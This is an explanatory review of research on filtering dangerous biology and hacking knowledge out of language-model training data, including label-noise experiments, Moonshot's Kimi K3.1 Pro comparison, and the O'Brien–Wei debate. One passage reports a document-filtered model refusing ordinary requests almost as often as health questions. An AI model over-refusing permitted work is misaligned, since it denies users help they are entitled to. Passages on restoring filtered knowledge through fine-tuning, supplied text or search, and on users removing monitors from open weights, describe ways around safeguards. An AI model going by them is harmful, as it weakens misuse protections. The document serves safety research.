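Rathi and Radford measured the effect of a worse classifier by spoiling the labels of a good one. Their best classifier agreed with the reference labels on a share $a = 0.89$ of tokens. If each of its labels is flipped with probability $r$, the error rate becomes

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

Models of up to 521 million parameters were trained at each of several levels of label noise. Flipping one label in ten, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. As errors were added, the slowdown on medical text fell steeply at first, then levelled off. A fairly good classifier is therefore much less useful than an excellent one.

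Random flips let through scattered words from nearly every medical document. A keyword list's mistakes are correlated, so it may leave every mention of an important fact in the training data.

Roland and colleagues tested a much larger failure by labelling only half of the training data and treating the rest as general text, so half of the target text reached the filtered models. These models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects the filter was supposed to remove. With complete labels, the two methods that closely tracked filtering had ratios of 0.61 and 0.69 at 200 million parameters. The comparison across sizes is rough, but it suggests that half of the target text restored more than half of the lost performance.

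Detachable modules did better on the same incomplete labels, with a ratio of 0.60. Roland and colleagues think labelled virology text first turns one module into a specialist, and that similar unlabelled text then mostly updates the same module. Deleting that module removes what the model learned from both. They haven't confirmed this explanation, and nobody has tested the advantage in very large models.

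A developer who keeps an ordinary filter can make it stricter. Raising recall from 98% to 99.5% would cut the missed text by three quarters but also remove more harmless text. In Rathi and Radford's comparison of thresholds, strict filters gave better combinations of high medical loss and low non-medical loss as the models grew, which fits their expectation that large models can learn the retained subjects from less text. But a model that learns efficiently from scarce harmless text should do the same with the little target text that the filter misses. Experiments on models of up to 521 million parameters can't establish which effect is larger at the frontier.

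Researchers running small experiments can label their data with a much stronger model than the one they are training, but a developer training its most capable model to date has only weaker models to use. O'Brien and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to build the keyword list for their 6.9-billion-parameter models, and Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 for some of their labels.

Rathi and Radford trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one to test whether it would outperform the weak one. Token-level classifiers did, but document-level classifiers performed worse. A weak labeller can probably recognise that a paper is about virology. It is less likely to recognise harmless-looking text that would help a strong model with a dangerous task, and Rathi and Radford note that their filter covers only knowledge related to the target topic. To measure how much the labeller's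 size matters, researchers could label one corpus with models of several sizes and train the same large model on each filtered version.

### Working out what the filter removed

Even a perfect filter might not keep a fact from a model that can infer it. People originally discovered every dangerous technique from other knowledge and experiments. A model that knows the surrounding science might be able to repeat some of that reasoning.

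A model can deduce only some of the facts that filtering removes. Some WMDP-Bio questions ask what a particular experiment observed, which is hard to deduce without the data. Others ask about general requirements that a good reasoner might deduce from ordinary biology. Small models get both kinds wrong, so the difference could appear only in larger models, which might answer more of the second kind correctly.

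The ability to derive a missing fact could appear suddenly as models improve. Suppose a model needs five correct steps to derive the fact, and gets each step right with probability $p$. Its chance of success is $p^5$, which rises from 3% at $p = 0.5$, too little to notice in a small experiment, to 77% at $p = 0.95$. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes, but a series of small models could easily show no sign of the ability before it appears.

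There is little direct evidence on whether larger models can reconstruct filtered knowledge through a chain of reasoning. In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, related non-viral proteins helped larger models more than smaller ones, which suggests that models get better at filling gaps from neighbouring data. That is much less than a chain of reasoning would require. The public language experiments were very unlikely to detect such reasoning. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, at 1.8 billion parameters, often couldn't write a sensible sentence about medicine, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on single questions, with no long chain of reasoning before the answer.

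Researchers could test this in a strong model without pretraining one from scratch. They could invent a field of science, with its own rules and measurements, and write documents about it. They would then continue training one copy of an existing open-weight model on all the documents, and another copy on the same documents with certain conclusions removed. Before training, they would sort the removed conclusions into those that follow from the remaining documents and those that are arbitrary. If more reasoning time helped the filtered model only with the first group, that would be evidence that it was inferring them. If it also helped with the arbitrary facts, some of them must have leaked into the training data.

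This test would show whether a strong model can infer missing facts when the rules are clear and the documents are tidy. Real biology is messier, and many of its practical difficulties only appear in the laboratory. A positive result would therefore prove that the problem exists, but would not measure how serious it is for biological weapons.

### Training after pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues skipped formal instruction tuning because their tests didn't need a fluent chatbot. Roland and colleagues also stopped after pretraining, and say post-training could either reinforce or weaken the separation between subjects. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, and the filtered ones still gave far worse medical answers than the unfiltered one. But their chat dataset was small and general. Frontier post-training is longer and may include practice at the kind of task a filter is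 meant to prevent.

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that knows nothing about a subject might be worse at recognising dangerous requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse health questions and answer other requests, using three seeds. The model trained with hidden medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and its refusals of ordinary requests didn't noticeably rise. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

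The researchers suspect that the first model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would work when a whole subject is missing but not for finer distinctions, and in a further test, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Developers who filter whole documents and plan to add refusals later therefore have a reason to test filtering and refusals together.

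Reinforcement learning may be a bigger problem for extrapolation. In this stage, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, so it can become good at something without reading about it. A filter that only checks text doesn't prevent that.

### A comparison at trillions of parameters

The best public evidence on these later stages comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models have, but K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the difference in compute per token is smaller.

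Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during post-training. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training (also called annealing) data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release openly, but kept general coding tasks.

The company then compared this version with one trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported the scores of both versions, and *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) added K3's.

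| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and 47.7 points without it, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The filtered model is still far more capable than its predecessor.

The score somewhat understates the target effect because the unfiltered model was close to the maximum. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If each version had a constant chance of success across all attempts and tasks, the two would solve about 54% and 43% of tasks on a single attempt, a gap of 12 points instead of 9.5.

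So much of the ability may have survived for several reasons. Moonshot removed data only from the later stages, so both versions could use whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The removal may also have missed some material. And the general coding tasks would have taught the model to fix flaws in programs, which takes many of the same skills as finding them. This last reason makes the result a poor guide to biology, where filtering more often targets specific facts.

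To separate these explanations, Moonshot would need to train four versions of the model, keeping or removing security data in pretraining and, independently, in later training. A control would drop the same number of ordinary coding tasks instead, to check whether the model simply got less coding practice. Even one extra pretraining run is very expensive at this size, but the same experiment could be run on a smaller coding model.

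Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, which is more modest than making the model harmless. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test. Removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to 81%. By that standard the filter helped, though 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

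### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train on text that other models have generated. If the generating model is unfiltered, its text can put target knowledge back into the data after the developer has filtered the web pages. If just 0.03% of a trillion generated tokens concerned the target domain, that would be 300 million tokens, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their hardest fine-tuning test.

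Generated text can also leave out whole topics. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have done badly on hacking tests because Moonshot trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so those answers would contain little on the subject. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of copying from an Anthropic model in this way. The explanation is speculative, and K3.1 Pro's much higher scores suggest that any such gap didn't last long once post-training increased.

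An ablation could measure the effect directly. Researchers would train copies of O'Brien and colleagues' public filtered and unfiltered models on the same set of general instructions, with answers from an unfiltered model in one version and a filtered model in the other. They should also run the answers through the original filter to test whether a filter designed for web pages still works on generated text. Each run on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.2% of the compute used to train one of the original models.

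### Long prompts and web search

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact in training if it can look it up. Given the targeted information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Prompts can now be very long, and K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for about 800 documents of the average length in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus.

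Suppose a model answers a question from memory with probability $a$, and otherwise finds and uses the answer online with probability $b$. Its chance of answering correctly is

$$s = a + (1-a)\,b.$$

If the unfiltered and filtered models are equally good at searching, the target effect becomes

$$(a_U - a_F)(1-b).$$

With $a_U = 80\%$ and $a_F = 30\%$, filtering lowers the score by 50 points without search, by 45 points if search succeeds 10% of the time, and by 5 points if it succeeds 90% of the time. Better search would make the same filter look much weaker, even if the gap in what the two models remember stayed the same.

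However, the filtered model may be worse at searching. It may not know which terms to look for, or may fail to recognise a bad source. If its searches succeed 70% of the time and the unfiltered model's succeed 90%, the gap is 19 points. O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant abstract, so their test did not measure how well the models search.

A better test would run the same pair of models with no help, with a search tool, and with the correct document. If the filtered model does well with the document but badly with the search tool, its missing knowledge is still limiting its performance. The test should also include tasks with many steps. A person can follow one search result, but a project that needs hundreds of facts may be much harder for a model that has to look up every one.

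### What developers disclose

Citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, Rathi and Radford report that most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. The case of gpt-oss showed that we can infer little about a filter's effect from knowing that it exists.

The 2025 system cards that O'Brien and colleagues quote are more informative about danger than about filtering, because none of the quoted statements compares a model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a critical level.

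Anthropic has said more about why it did not rely on filtering. Jerry Wei, who works on its safeguards against misuse, wrote that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those areas. Broader filters had mixed results. Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model would be much less useful to scientists. He also expected search tools to make filtering even less effective. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor conversations, though Wei thought filtering might suit subjects with few harmless uses.

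This evidence comes from a frontier developer, but it doesn't include model sizes, scores or a description of the filters, and parts of it are predictions rather than results. It is therefore hard to weigh against the published experiments.

### Disagreement about how long filtering will work

Kyle O'Brien, who co-led Deep Ignorance, responded to Wei's account by asking how careful the filters were, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The choice of test mattered too, since a model can lose textbook knowledge and still do well on a practical task, or the reverse. O'Brien thought the results at 7 billion parameters showed that a model could keep college-level biology while losing much of the dangerous knowledge.

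The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wei's narrow filter removed only text directly about weapons, while O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed nearly a tenth of all documents. Wei also set a higher standard for success, since a model can score close to chance on WMDP-Bio and still be useful to someone who gives it the right papers. They still disagree about whether a broad filter would make a frontier model lose too much harmless scientific knowledge, and neither side has published the experiment that would settle it.

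O'Brien suggested that a developer could reduce that drawback by releasing a filtered model to the public, then training a copy on the removed text for registered biologists. Rathi and Radford made a similar proposal. This could work for models that stay on a company's servers, but it doesn't help a scientist who needs an open-weight model.

Another objection is that filtering becomes unnecessary once models can search, because the developer then needs another safeguard to stop the model from using dangerous information it finds online, and that safeguard would presumably also stop it from using what it remembers. This is a good argument if the safeguard is very reliable. If it sometimes fails, a filter still helps, because a model that has to look up or work out each step gives a monitor more chances to notice misuse. Rathi and Radford make this point about models that reason in writing.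 With open weights, users can remove the monitor, so the case for filtering depends on how hard the missing knowledge is to restore.

By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more worried about that case. O'Brien still thought that filtering prevented models from learning, but that anyone with the weights could fine-tune the model or supply the missing text, and that aggressive filtering would not hold up as capabilities improved. O'Brien had once discounted the danger from search because a person could use the same search tool without a model, but changed that view after working with coding agents, which greatly helped even people who already knew how to code. O'Brien now thought the original paper had made filtering look too good, and wanted open-weight developers to invest in models that resist tampering.

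Others doubted that many companies treat filtering as a complete solution, and at least one researcher had grown more optimistic about it. O'Brien's change of mind came mostly from a different view of how people would attack and use models, without any new result showing that filtering itself fails at scale. That view is a strong argument against relying on a filter alone, but it leaves open how large the target effect would be in a frontier model.

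EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, hoped to study that question in 2026. O'Brien said in the first half of the year that they lacked the compute and might not start until the second half. No such study seems to have appeared by early December.
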